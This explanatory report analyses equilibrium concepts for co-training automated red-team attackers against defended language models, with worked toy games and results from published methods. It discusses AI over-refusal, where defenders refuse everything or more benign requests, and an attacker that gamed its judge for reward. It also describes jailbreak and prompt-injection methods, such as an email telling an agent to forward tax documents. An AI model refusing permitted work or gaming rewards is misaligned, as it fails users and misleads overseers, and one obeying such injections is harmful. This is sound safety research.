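# Equilibrium concepts for co-training automated red-teamers and defended language models

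## What co-training is and how it becomes a game

Co-training is a method of making a language model harder to misuse by training it against a second language model that tries to make it fail. The second model, called the attacker or red-teamer, writes prompts, and the first, called the defender, learns to respond safely and usefully to whatever prompt it receives. Each adapts as the other improves. Research groups and companies have published several versions of the method since 2025, and some of them justify it with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. They argue that training moves the two models towards an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that a defender at the equilibrium is safe. But game theorists have defined many kinds of equilibrium, and a guarantee that holds at one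 kind may fail at another.

Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works for someone else. In an everyday example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an agent, a model that can act through other software, to summarise unread email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. He, Wang and colleagues point out in *PIPETTE* (2026) that the two attacks call for different behaviour. Refusing is enough to defeat a jailbreak, but an agent that stops work when it meets an injection has still failed its user, who asked for something harmless.

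### Why developers train an attacker

The obvious defence is to collect prompts that have worked and train the model to resist them, but human red-teamers find such prompts slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company uses automated attackers partly because human exercises cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs. In the technical paper of the same name, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) add that models quickly overfit to a limited collection, learning to resist the patterns in it while remaining vulnerable to others.

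*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how open 12 published defences remain to attack, using methods fitted to each one. One method was a search in which a language model rewrites candidate prompts, a program keeps the most promising, and the cycle repeats. Another trained the attacking model, and a third was a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates (the share of attempts or test cases in which the defender fails) near zero. Against the adaptive attacks, the rate passed 90% for most of them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained on prepared examples of prompt injection, went from 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% under the search. The attackers had a great deal of computing power, so a casual user would not reach these rates. Still, a good score on a fixed test evidently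 predicts little about how well a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

Nasr and colleagues look for a remedy in earlier research on image classifiers. In that research, the only training that gave meaningful protection computed new attacks against the current model inside the training loop, and it protected only against the kinds of attack covered by that search.

A trained attacker can also get stuck on one strategy, which makes it little better than a list of attacks. He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that train an attacker against a fixed defender. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and RL-Hammer's 33.39%. Yet after training on PISmith's successful attacks, the model still failed 47.5% of the time under the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.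 He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to repetition, because the attacker rewords one strategy thousands of times and the defender learns to resist only that strategy.

Co-training is supposed to keep attacks varied, because a trick stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it, and the attacker has to find another. But in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) co-trained attackers and defenders and found that the attacks still tended to lose variety.

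### One round of co-training

A round begins with a seed request from a dataset. One harmful seed is "develop a program that deletes government files", an example from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Self-RedTeam method. The attacker rewrites the seed into an attack prompt that keeps the aim but disguises it, perhaps as a records clerk's request for a clean-up tool. The defender answers the disguised prompt without seeing the seed. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the exchange.

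In Bullwinkel and colleagues' set-up, the judge rates from 0 to 1 how far the answer fulfils the harmful aim. The attacker receives that rating as a reward, and the defender receives one minus the rating. The attacker is also rewarded for qualities of the prompt itself, including faithfulness to the seed.

If every seed were harmful, a defender could score perfectly by refusing everything. Developers therefore mix in benign seeds. Liu and colleagues pair the example above with the benign seed "develop a program that reads public government files". For a benign seed, the attacker tries to make the innocent request look suspicious, and the defender is rewarded for helping.

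In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts each model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-reward outputs more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, compares several outputs from the same starting point. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts from one seed, and they receive rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the first prompt is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and the others are about 0.6 below it. The update makes prompts like the first more likely and prompts like the others less likely. The defender's update does the same with several answers to one prompt.

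If all four prompts fail equally, every difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. A defender that is too strong early on can therefore stall the process. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone for a while to keep the defender from dominating.

The next round starts from the updated models. Bullwinkel and colleagues freeze one model while they update the other and then swap, as do Wen, He and colleagues (2026) in *MAGIC*. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) update both models at every step.

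### Notation and basic terms

Write x for an attack prompt and y for the defender's answer. The attacker's policy ρ(x) gives the probability that it sends x. The defender's policy π(y|x) gives the probability that it answers y when it has received x. The judge's scores become the rewards r_A(x, y) for the attacker and r_D(x, y) for the defender. (In practice the attacker's prompt and the judge's score depend on the seed too; the notation leaves the seed out where it makes no difference.) The defender's average reward is then

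U_D(ρ, π) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r_D(x, y),

and U_A(ρ, π) is the same sum with r_A in place of r_D. Training pushes ρ towards a higher U_A and π towards a higher U_D. Since each average depends on both policies, neither model has a fixed target to aim at, and this is what makes the situation a game.

A *strategy* is a plan for every situation a player could meet. The defender's strategy must cover every possible prompt, including prompts that nobody ever sends. A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, like a goalkeeper who dives left for 60% of penalties. Language models normally choose their words at random, so ρ and π are usually mixed. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent's strategy. For instance, an attacker's best response to a fixed π is to send only prompts with the highest expected r_A.

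A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other's loss, r_A = −r_D, and *general-sum* if nothing requires this. The judge's rating and one minus the rating sum to one instead of zero, but the constant doesn't change either side's best response, so these rewards alone behave like those of a zero-sum game. Prompt injection easily produces a general-sum game. When an agent halts at a suspicious email, both sides lose, because the attacker does not get the documents and the user does not get the summary.

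John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a *value*. This is a number v such that the defender has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the attacker does, while the attacker has one that holds the defender to at most v. *Exploitability* is the distance by which a given strategy falls short of the value against its strongest opponent:

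exploitability(π) = v − min_ρ U_D(ρ, π).

The minimum is over every attacker the game allows, but a training run includes only one or a few. A defender can do very well against those and still be highly exploitable. Meta SecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% reflects this kind of gap between the attacks on a list and the strongest attack anyone had looked for.

### Who moves first

Writers on adversarial training disagree about which side moves first, and much of the disagreement comes from running together two different orders of play.

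Within an exchange, the attacker moves first by selecting a prompt, and the defender selects an answer after seeing it. Wen and colleagues formalise this order and criticise earlier co-training frameworks for modelling the two moves as if neither side saw the other's. Moving second gives the defender an advantage, since it can fit each answer to the prompt.

Across the life of a model, the developer moves first. It trains the defender, fixes the weights and releases the model, and then outside attackers start probing it. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's architecture and its defence, and who can query the deployed model repeatedly and observe the results. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) uses the same order for much simpler prediction models, whose owners choose the parameters before an attacker observes them and alters the data. A developer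 can retrain, but each release starts the same sequence again, with the developer committing first. OpenAI, for example, trained a new version of its browser agent on attacks that its automated attacker had found, released it to all users, and expects adversaries to keep adapting.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) defines the zero-sum case, in which a leader picks a strategy knowing that a follower will see it and choose the reply that is worst for the leader. Two later papers identify the leader differently. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) casts the attacker as leader because the attacker crafts the examples and the defender then updates its model. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*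 (2026), the leader is whichever side learns slowly while the other adapts fully to it, so a model is the leader if its adversary trains to convergence between the model's updates. Each description fits some training schedule, but only the second fits the period after release, when the defender's weights are fixed and the attacker keeps learning.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, mix the two orders within one model. They introduce the defender as a leader who commits to a safety policy, which is a fair description of a release. Their formal game then applies the same order to each round of a conversation, where the defender commits to a reply and the attacker reads it and sends the next prompt. Committing to a single reply is much weaker than committing to a policy, because it leaves open how the defender will treat every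 other prompt.

The two orders are compatible because the developer chooses a whole plan, π, rather than each response separately. An attacker who may have studied π then chooses a prompt x, and the fixed π produces the response y. The defender therefore receives each prompt before answering, but the developer has already settled how it will answer, so a prompt that π handles badly will keep working until the next release.

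### The two-check game

Real games between language models are far too large to solve by hand, so this report tests each equilibrium concept on the same toy game. A service receives requests, some of them attacks, and can run only one of two checks on each request. One check stops every attack of family A, and the other stops every attack of family B. The service cannot tell from the text which family an attack belongs to, so it picks a check at random, running the A check with probability c and the B check with probability 1 − c. The developer loses 3 if an A attack gets through, 1 if a B attack gets through, and nothing if the attack is stopped.

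| Cost to the developer | Attack from family A | Attack from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Check for A (probability c) | 0 | 1 |
| Check for B (probability 1 − c) | 3 | 0 |

The average loss is 3(1 − c) from an A attack and c from a B attack. If the service tosses a fair coin, so that c = 0.5, these losses are 1.5 and 0.5.

Here c is the developer's entire strategy and corresponds to π, while the attacker's ρ is the probability of choosing A over B. The rules deliberately leave open what the attacker gains from a success, whether it knows c before it chooses, and how reliably it picks the better option. Equilibrium concepts make different assumptions about these points and can lead to different recommended values of c. Security agencies have faced this problem on a larger scale since 2007, with patrols in place of checks.

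The toy game lists every attack, but people who write to a deployed model can send any text. A defender may be safe on the prompts that its training partner tends to send, or safe on average over them, without being safe on every prompt that someone could write. The opponent also varies. It might be the attacker from training, an ideal adversary that always finds the best response, or a person trying a trick they read about online and only partly remember. A claim that the defender is safe at equilibrium therefore means little without a stated opponent and set of prompts.

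## Nash equilibrium when attacker and defender are exact opposites

The simplest version of the co-training game is zero-sum. One number then describes the outcome for both sides, so U_D(ρ, π) can lose its subscript and become U(ρ, π). A pair of policies (ρ*, π*) is a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every other attacker ρ and every other defender π,

U(ρ*, π) ≤ U(ρ*, π*) ≤ U(ρ, π*).

The left-hand inequality means that no other defender does better against ρ* than π* does. The right-hand inequality means that no other attacker reduces π*'s payoff more than ρ* does.

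### Why Nash, maximin, minimax and Stackelberg agree here

A cautious developer might ignore equilibrium and pick the defender with the highest worst-case reward. This *maximin* strategy solves max_π min_ρ U(ρ, π). A cautious attacker picks the *minimax* strategy, which holds even the best defender to the lowest possible reward, min_ρ max_π U(ρ, π). If both sides may randomise, these two numbers both equal the value v, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

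Every equilibrium defender is a maximin defender. The right-hand inequality means that π* earns at least U(ρ*, π*) against every attacker. The left-hand inequality means that no defender earns more than that against ρ*, so no defender has a better worst case. By the same reasoning, ρ* is a minimax strategy. Conversely, any maximin defender and any minimax attacker form an equilibrium, so if two equilibria exchange defenders, both remain equilibria.

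Now suppose the developer moves first and the attacker studies π before replying, as in a Stackelberg game. The attacker's best reply is by definition the worst one for the defender, so the developer again picks the π with the best worst case. Ties don't change this, because two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves the same result for games in which the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain. The order of moves therefore doesn't matter here, as long as the developer can commit to a mixed strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) traces this equivalence to von Neumann's theorem. The equivalence may fail outside zero-sum games, and the paper points out that real security games are generally not zero-sum.

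In the zero-sum version of the two-check game, let q be the probability that the attacker sends an A attack. The expected loss is

3q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c.

The attacker will mix the two families only if they do the same expected damage, which requires 3(1 − c) = c, so c = 3/4. The service will mix its checks only if they lead to the same expected loss. Checking for A lets the B attacks through, for an expected loss of 1 − q, while checking for B gives an expected loss of 3q, so q = 1/4. The expected loss is then 0.75. The attacker sends the more damaging attack only a quarter of the time because the service usually checks for it.

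A service that tosses a fair coin can lose 1.5 to an attacker who sends only A, so its exploitability is 0.75. A service that always checks for A loses 1 to an attacker who sends only B, so its exploitability is 0.25.

The equilibrium attacker, though, is a poor test of a defender. Against q = 1/4, the defender loses exactly 0.75 whatever the value of c. This includes c = 0, where the defender would lose 3 if the attacker switched to A. So even if co-training produced an equilibrium attacker, the defender's score against it would not show whether the defender had reached equilibrium too.

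The two sides may not reach the equilibrium by reacting to each other. If the service checks only for A, the attacker's best response is to send only B. The service then checks only for B, the attacker switches to A, the service goes back to checking only for A, and the cycle repeats.

### The Self-RedTeam theorem

Liu and colleagues use this framework to argue that the endpoint of their Self-RedTeam method is a safe model. In their idealised game, the judge gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer, something between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a bare refusal. Their theorem is that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt earns at least 0 and is therefore safe. The proof is by contradiction:

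1. Suppose that some prompt x₀ draws an unsafe answer from π*.
2. An attacker who sent only x₀ would hold the defender to −1. Since ρ* is a best response, it must do at least as well for the attacker, so U(ρ*, π*) = −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything and earn 0 against ρ*.
4. So π* was not a best response after all, and the pair was not an equilibrium.

The argument covers prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to any of them. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low failure rate on a test set.

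However, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, whereas language models usually sample their answers. With random answers, the same argument shows only that the *average* reward on each prompt is at least 0. For example, if a prompt draws an unsafe answer (worth −1) 20% of the time and a safe answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. An attacker who can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the defender can keep this flaw at equilibrium. The argument rules out unsafe answers completely only where no safe answer scores above 0. This flaw is one case of a wider problem with prompts the attacker doesn't send, which subgame-perfect equilibrium is meant to solve.

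### What the proof assumes

Step 3 holds only if the model can always refuse and a refusal never scores below 0. A language model can refuse any request, but the developer decides whether the reward penalizes refusals.

The judge also has to be accurate, since "safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge's score. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an attacker that was rewarded only for attack success. Its rewards kept rising while its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests they were supposed to disguise. One seed prompt was a request for a social security number. The attacker's version contained only rules for formatting the response, yet the evaluator gave it a high score. Such mistakes waste the attacker's effort, while the opposite mistake, scoring a harmful answer as safe, would leave real harm in place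 even at a perfect equilibrium.

Step 2 assumes that the attacker can switch to sending only x₀. A trained attacker finds better prompts through small changes to its weights, and Liu and colleagues also penalise it for drifting from the starting model or changing the intent of the seed. If it never finds x₀, the two models can appear to have settled while x₀ still works. The minimax theorem is similarly limited, to finite games. A cap on prompt length makes the game finite in principle, but whether equilibrium guarantees are meaningful in an open-ended attack space is a separate question.

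Finally, training has to converge. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. *DACE* (2026) describes two common ways training fails to reach it and proposes changes to prevent them. In one, the attacker narrows to a few high-reward attacks. In the other, the defender forgets how to resist earlier attacks.

### How Self-RedTeam performs

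In the actual system, one model plays both roles under different instructions, and each role reasons privately before it writes. The judge, WildGuard, is a 7-billion-parameter classifier that decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one fixed amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

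Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half benign, from the synthetic dataset WildJailbreak. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The full method also includes supervised training on the model's own earlier answers, because training on the game alone made the models worse at open-ended conversation.

They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with its safety training already removed. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, which were not among the seeds.

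| Model | Attack success, harmful prompts in disguise | Compliance, benign prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

Some of the improvement would have come from any safety training. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the 14B defender on a fixed set of attacks, with the same supervised component, attack success on the disguised prompts was 50.5%, compared with 37.2% after co-training. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules, attack success was about 10% with both methods.

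Co-training produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, whereas no tactic appeared in more than 30% of the co-trained attacker's prompts.

Adaptive attacks show how far the trained models are from the theorem's equilibrium. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's replies, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the trained 14B model, down from 21.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The theorem covers a game with a single prompt, so the multi-turn X-Teaming result doesn't bear on it directly. PAIR's attacks do fit that game, and an equilibrium defender with fixed answers would stop all of them.

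The judge probably doesn't explain the gains. PAIR and X-Teaming used different judges from the one in training. A 7B model trained with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, also did better than the WildGuard-trained version on most of the safety benchmarks.

### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but object that its guarantee is too weak, because a defender can satisfy it and still be useless.

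A game with two prompts can have one Nash equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything and another in which it refuses only the harmful request. The first prompt is a request for help with a crime, and the defender earns −1 for helping and 0 for refusing. The second is a request for a recipe, and the defender earns 0.8 for helping and 0 for refusing. A defender that refuses both earns 0 whatever the attacker does, so the attacker may as well send only the criminal request. No defender can earn more than 0 against that attacker, so refusing both is a best response and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the defender instead refuses the criminal request and supplies the recipe, the attacker's best response is still to send only the criminal request. Neither side can improve, so this pair is also a Nash equilibrium.

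La Malfa and colleagues call the second defender an oracle, because in general it gives the safest and most helpful answer possible to every prompt. Many other defenders fall between these two, such as one that provides the recipe half the time.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, which is 0 in this example, so the paper is wrong to present the refuser and the oracle as the lowest and highest payoffs that a defender can get at equilibrium. The two defenders differ only in how they treat benign prompts that the attacker has stopped sending. This is worse for training than a difference in payoff would be, because identical rewards don't push the model from refusing towards helping.

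*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to conversations, where an attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that look innocent separately. If the game includes only malicious attackers, a defender that always refuses never fails and is therefore optimal. The paper suggests changing the objective so that, among defenders that never fail, the best is the one that gives benign users the most help in the worst case. This rules out always refusing whenever a safe and helpful alternative exists. There may be no such alternative if the defender sees only the latest message, because the same message can be innocent in one conversation and the last piece of an attack in another.

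### Putting benign requests back

The refusal result depends on who chooses the mix of requests. In the two-prompt game, the attacker could choose never to ask for the recipe. If the developer instead requires half of all requests to be benign, the refuser still earns 0, but the oracle earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Refusing everything is then no longer a best response, so that equilibrium disappears.

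Self-RedTeam is much closer to this second game. Half of its seeds are benign, the attacker earns a reward for preserving each seed's intent, and the defender loses reward for refusing a benign prompt. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their model and treat the omission as harmless, but the seeds stop the attacker from sending only harmful requests. Their objection therefore shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model, but not that Self-RedTeam's training rewards a model for refusing everything.

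A milder form of the problem remains. Suppose each of the two parts of Self-RedTeam's reward is worth 1. The defender then earns 2 for refusing a harmful prompt, −2 for answering it harmfully, 2 for answering a benign prompt and 0 for refusing it. If the defender can't tell which prompts in a group are harmful, it has to treat them all alike. If half the group is benign, refusing earns 1 on average and answering earns 0, so the defender should refuse the whole group, even though it is penalized for each benign prompt it refuses.

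Results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this account. When Liu and colleagues removed both the private reasoning and the supervised component, attack success on disguised prompts fell to 2.4%, but the model complied with only 52.8% of disguised benign prompts. Refusals rose on these prompts, where harmful and benign requests were hardest to tell apart, but the model still answered 98.5% of the prompts in XSTest, which are plainly worded and only sound dangerous.

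*Reflections and Fragments* reports a similar but smaller shift in training that also included benign seeds. On WildJailbreak, attack success against a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma 4 model, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2% and benign refusals rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

Adding more benign requests would make the defender more willing to answer, but it would also undermine the safety theorem. If 80% of the indistinguishable prompts are benign, refusing earns 0.4 on average and answering earns 1.2, so the defender's best response is to answer them all, including the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if "must not refuse benign queries" is treated as a constraint on the defender. But that constraint forbids refusing everything, which is the policy that step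 3 of the proof relies on. The proof would then need to fall back on a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one, which is possible only if the two are distinguishable. Paulus and colleagues go further and question whether the rewards should be zero-sum at all.

### When both players share one set of weights

La Malfa and colleagues' second objection is that Self-RedTeam trains one model for both roles, so every update to the defender also changes the attacker.

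Let θ stand for the shared weights and r for the defender's reward. Each role receives credit only for the words it wrote, so the directions in which the two roles want to move the weights are

g_D = E[r ∇ log π_θ(y|x)] for the defender, and

g_A = −E[r ∇ log π_θ(x)] for the attacker.

Here ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the change to the weights that most increases the log-probability of the answer y, and E is the average over exchanges. Training adds the two directions together:

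g_D + g_A = E[r (∇ log π_θ(y|x) − ∇ log π_θ(x))].

When the defender resists an attack and r is positive, this update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack prompt less likely. When the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the prompt more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. Exactly the same changes would apply to two separate models. The difficulty here is that both changes act on the same weights.

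A step of size η along g_D also alters the attacker's prompts, which changes the attacker's reward by roughly η times the dot product g_A · g_D. If the dot product is negative, improving the defender makes the attacker weaker. For example, suppose the model has only two weights, with g_D = (1, 0) and g_A = (−0.8, 0.6). The combined update is their sum, (0.2, 0.6), which moves each role only a fifth as far in its own direction as a separate update would. The defender learns more slowly and faces a weaker opponent. La Malfa and colleagues call the result self-consistency, meaning the model learns to agree with itself and the attacks stop putting pressure on the defence.

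This also means that training can stop at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. If g_A = −g_D, the sum is zero and training stops, even though either role could still improve if the other stayed fixed. The theorem doesn't apply to such a point, although it may look like convergence.

The algebra shows that interference is possible, but not how large it is. The roles have different instructions, and in a large network they might rely on mostly different weights, which would keep the dot product near zero. *Reflections and Fragments* measures the two gradients episode by episode and reports that they conflict when one model learns both roles. But the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks suggests that some of the pressure remains. Other developers avoid the issue by keeping the players separate. Wallace and colleagues, for example, train GPT-Red alongside a collection of defender models.

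### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

Training two full models takes a lot of compute. La Malfa and colleagues propose an alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and gives each role its own *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. For the 7B model, an adapter adds about 80 million weights, or 1.1% of the total. The attacker's updates can no longer overwrite the defender's, although each role still changes the text that the other learns from. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that a small enough step then improves the defender against the current attacker, but notes that this doesn't imply convergence to an equilibrium.

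La Malfa and colleagues compared the untrained Qwen2.5 models, Self-RedTeam and their own method. Each cell lists their attack success in that order, and lower is better. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, combined here with ready-made attacks.

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% / 88.5% / 72.1% | 67.7% / 60.3% / 32.0% | 24.1% / 15.6% / 8.8% |
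| 7B | 89.7% / 72.6% / 75.6% | 61.3% / 42.3% / 38.3% | 23.4% / 15.6% / 15.6% |
| 14B | 84.5% / 66.1% / 70.6% | 64.7% / 46.7% / 44.6% | 11.9% / 5.6% / 9.3% |

Separate adapters clearly outperform Self-RedTeam's shared weights at 3B, perform about the same at 7B and mostly do worse at 14B. If sharing weights prevented adversarial training from working, the advantage of separate adapters should persist at larger sizes. A larger model may have more room to keep the roles apart. The comparison can't confirm this, because the methods differ in more than weight sharing. Self-RedTeam updates the whole model, while the new method trains only small adapters. A single adapter shared by both roles would have been the natural control.

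Self-RedTeam also performs much worse in this retest than in its original evaluation, where attack success against the 3B model on WildJailbreak fell from 86.6% to 53.9%. Differences in checkpoints or prompt formats may explain some of the gap, but it is larger than most of the differences between the two methods.

The evidence on attackers is more favourable to separation. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise and sent the results to the same untrained model, with GPT-5.4 as judge. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% of the time at 3B and 9% at 7B, while attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% and 24% of the time. In cross-play, where each method's attacker faces the other's defender, the success rates were 6% at both sizes for Self-RedTeam's attackers, and 17% and 18% for attackers with their own adapters. The paper gives no cross-play rates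 for 14B, the size at which separation seemed to help the defender least.

According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, part of the gap at 3B arose because the shared-weight attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of writing the prompt. At 7B this was much less common, and the adapter-trained attacker was better at disguising its aim.

Separate adapters also have problems. One 7B run collapsed into nonsense. Its measured attack success rate reached 100% on two benchmarks, and its compliance with benign XSTest prompts fell to 3.2%. For the successful 7B run, the paper reports XSTest compliance as 88.4% in one place and 91.5% in another. The untrained model scored 91.2%, between the two figures, so it's unclear whether training made the model more likely to refuse benign prompts.

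*Reflections and Fragments* provides the most direct check on how close this kind of training comes to equilibrium. It tested the Qwen3.6 model on 1,040 harmful goals, with trained and untrained versions in each role:

| Attack success | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

Training improved both players, and the defender's gains persisted against the stronger attacker. But in a game with only malicious requests, refusing everything would reduce the failure rate to zero, so the game's value is zero. The trained defender fails 10.9% of the time against one attacker, so its exploitability is at least 0.109. In the same tests, its refusal rate on benign requests rose from 2.1% to 7.4%.

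## Subgame-perfect equilibrium: answers to prompts the attacker does not send

A Nash equilibrium leaves the defender a lot of freedom in how it answers prompts that the attacker never sends, because those answers don't affect its average reward. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept for games in which the players take turns. A *subgame* is the rest of a game from some point onwards, provided the player who moves next knows exactly which point the game has reached. A Nash equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that are never reached in play.

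In the co-training game the defender reads the prompt before it answers, so each prompt x opens a subgame in which the answer is the only move left. A pair (ρ*, π*) is therefore subgame-perfect if

- for every prompt x, π*(·|x) maximises Σ_y π(y|x) r_D(x, y), and
- ρ* maximises U_A(ρ, π*).

A Nash equilibrium places the same condition on the attacker but requires π* to maximise only the average over the prompts that ρ* sends.

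Han and Zhu extend the idea to conversations, where a new subgame begins after every exchange. Their definition requires the best continuation from every possible history, so the defender must reply well even after giving a reply it should not have given.

### A Nash equilibrium with unsafe answers

This example changes the second prompt in the earlier two-prompt game. Prompt x₁ is still the request for help with a crime, and the defender earns −1 for helping and 0 for refusing. Prompt x₂ is now an ordinary question, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, +1 for a safe and helpful answer, and 0 for refusing. Suppose the attacker always sends x₁. The defender refuses x₁, but if it received x₂, it would give the unsafe answer or the helpful one with equal probability.

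The attacker gains nothing by switching from x₁ to x₂, because the defender earns 0 on x₁ and would average 0 on x₂. The defender can't earn more than 0 on x₁, and improving its answers to x₂ wouldn't raise its reward because the attacker never sends x₂. The pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0. But half of the defender's answers to x₂ would be unsafe, so an outsider who sends x₂ twice has a 75% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

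How much unsafe behaviour is possible depends on how much the game rewards helpfulness. If an unsafe answer is worth −1, the best safe answer is worth h and the game's value is v, then the share q of unsafe answers to an unsent prompt must satisfy h(1 − q) − q ≥ v, or q ≤ (h − v)/(1 + h). This upper limit is one half in this example and would be one third if h were 0.5. The Self-RedTeam theorem of Liu and colleagues allows such a defender, but subgame perfection excludes it because the only best response to x₂ is always to give the helpful answer.

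### MAGIC's theorem

Wen and colleagues build their method, MAGIC, around this stricter concept. They call an answer safe if r_D(x, y) ≥ 0, and they assume that every prompt has a fallback answer, such as a refusal, that is worth at least 0. Their theorem is that at any subgame-perfect equilibrium, every answer that the defender gives with positive probability, to any prompt at all, is safe. The proof takes one prompt at a time:

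1. Let M(x) be the highest reward that any answer to x can earn. The fallback earns at least 0, so M(x) ≥ 0.
2. A defender that always gave the best answer would earn M(x), so the equilibrium defender must average M(x) as well.
3. No answer earns more than M(x). If the defender sometimes gave an answer worth less, nothing could make up the difference, and its average would fall below M(x).
4. Every answer that it gives to x therefore earns exactly M(x), which is at least 0.

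Unlike Self-RedTeam's theorem, which covers averages, this result covers individual answers, but it holds only at an exact optimum. If unsafe answers are worth −1 and the defender's average on x falls short of M(x) by ε, up to a fraction ε/(1 + M(x)) of its answers could be unsafe. With M(x) = 1, a shortfall of 0.02 allows up to one unsafe answer in a hundred. *DACE*, which shares several authors with MAGIC, describes the equilibrium as idealised and reports that real training tends to settle in local optima.

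### How MAGIC trains the two models

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender to avoid the conflicting updates that shared weights can cause. A safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first teach the attacker from examples. They start from SorryBench, which has 440 harmful requests and 8,800 disguised versions of them, and have Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning that leads from each request to its disguise. They add 20,000 benign prompts that another model rewrote to look suspicious.

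Reinforcement learning then alternates between the models, with 15 steps for the defender followed by 15 for the attacker. During the defender's turn, the frozen attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender gives four answers to it. The update compares these four answers, which pushes the defender towards the best response to that prompt. During the attacker's turn, the attacker writes four prompts per seed, and the frozen defender stands in for the theorem's ideal defender.

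The defender gains 1 if the classifier Qwen3Guard labels its answer safe and loses 1 if the label is "unsafe" or "controversial". It also gains 0.5 for refusing a harmful seed or complying with a benign one, and loses 0.5 for the reverse. A safe answer totals 0.5 or 1.5 and any other answer −0.5 or −1.5, so the reward is negative exactly when the classifier does not label the answer safe. This fits the theorem's definition of safety, and a refusal labeled safe always works as the fallback. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, plus 0.5 if it follows the required format or minus 0.5 if it doesn't.

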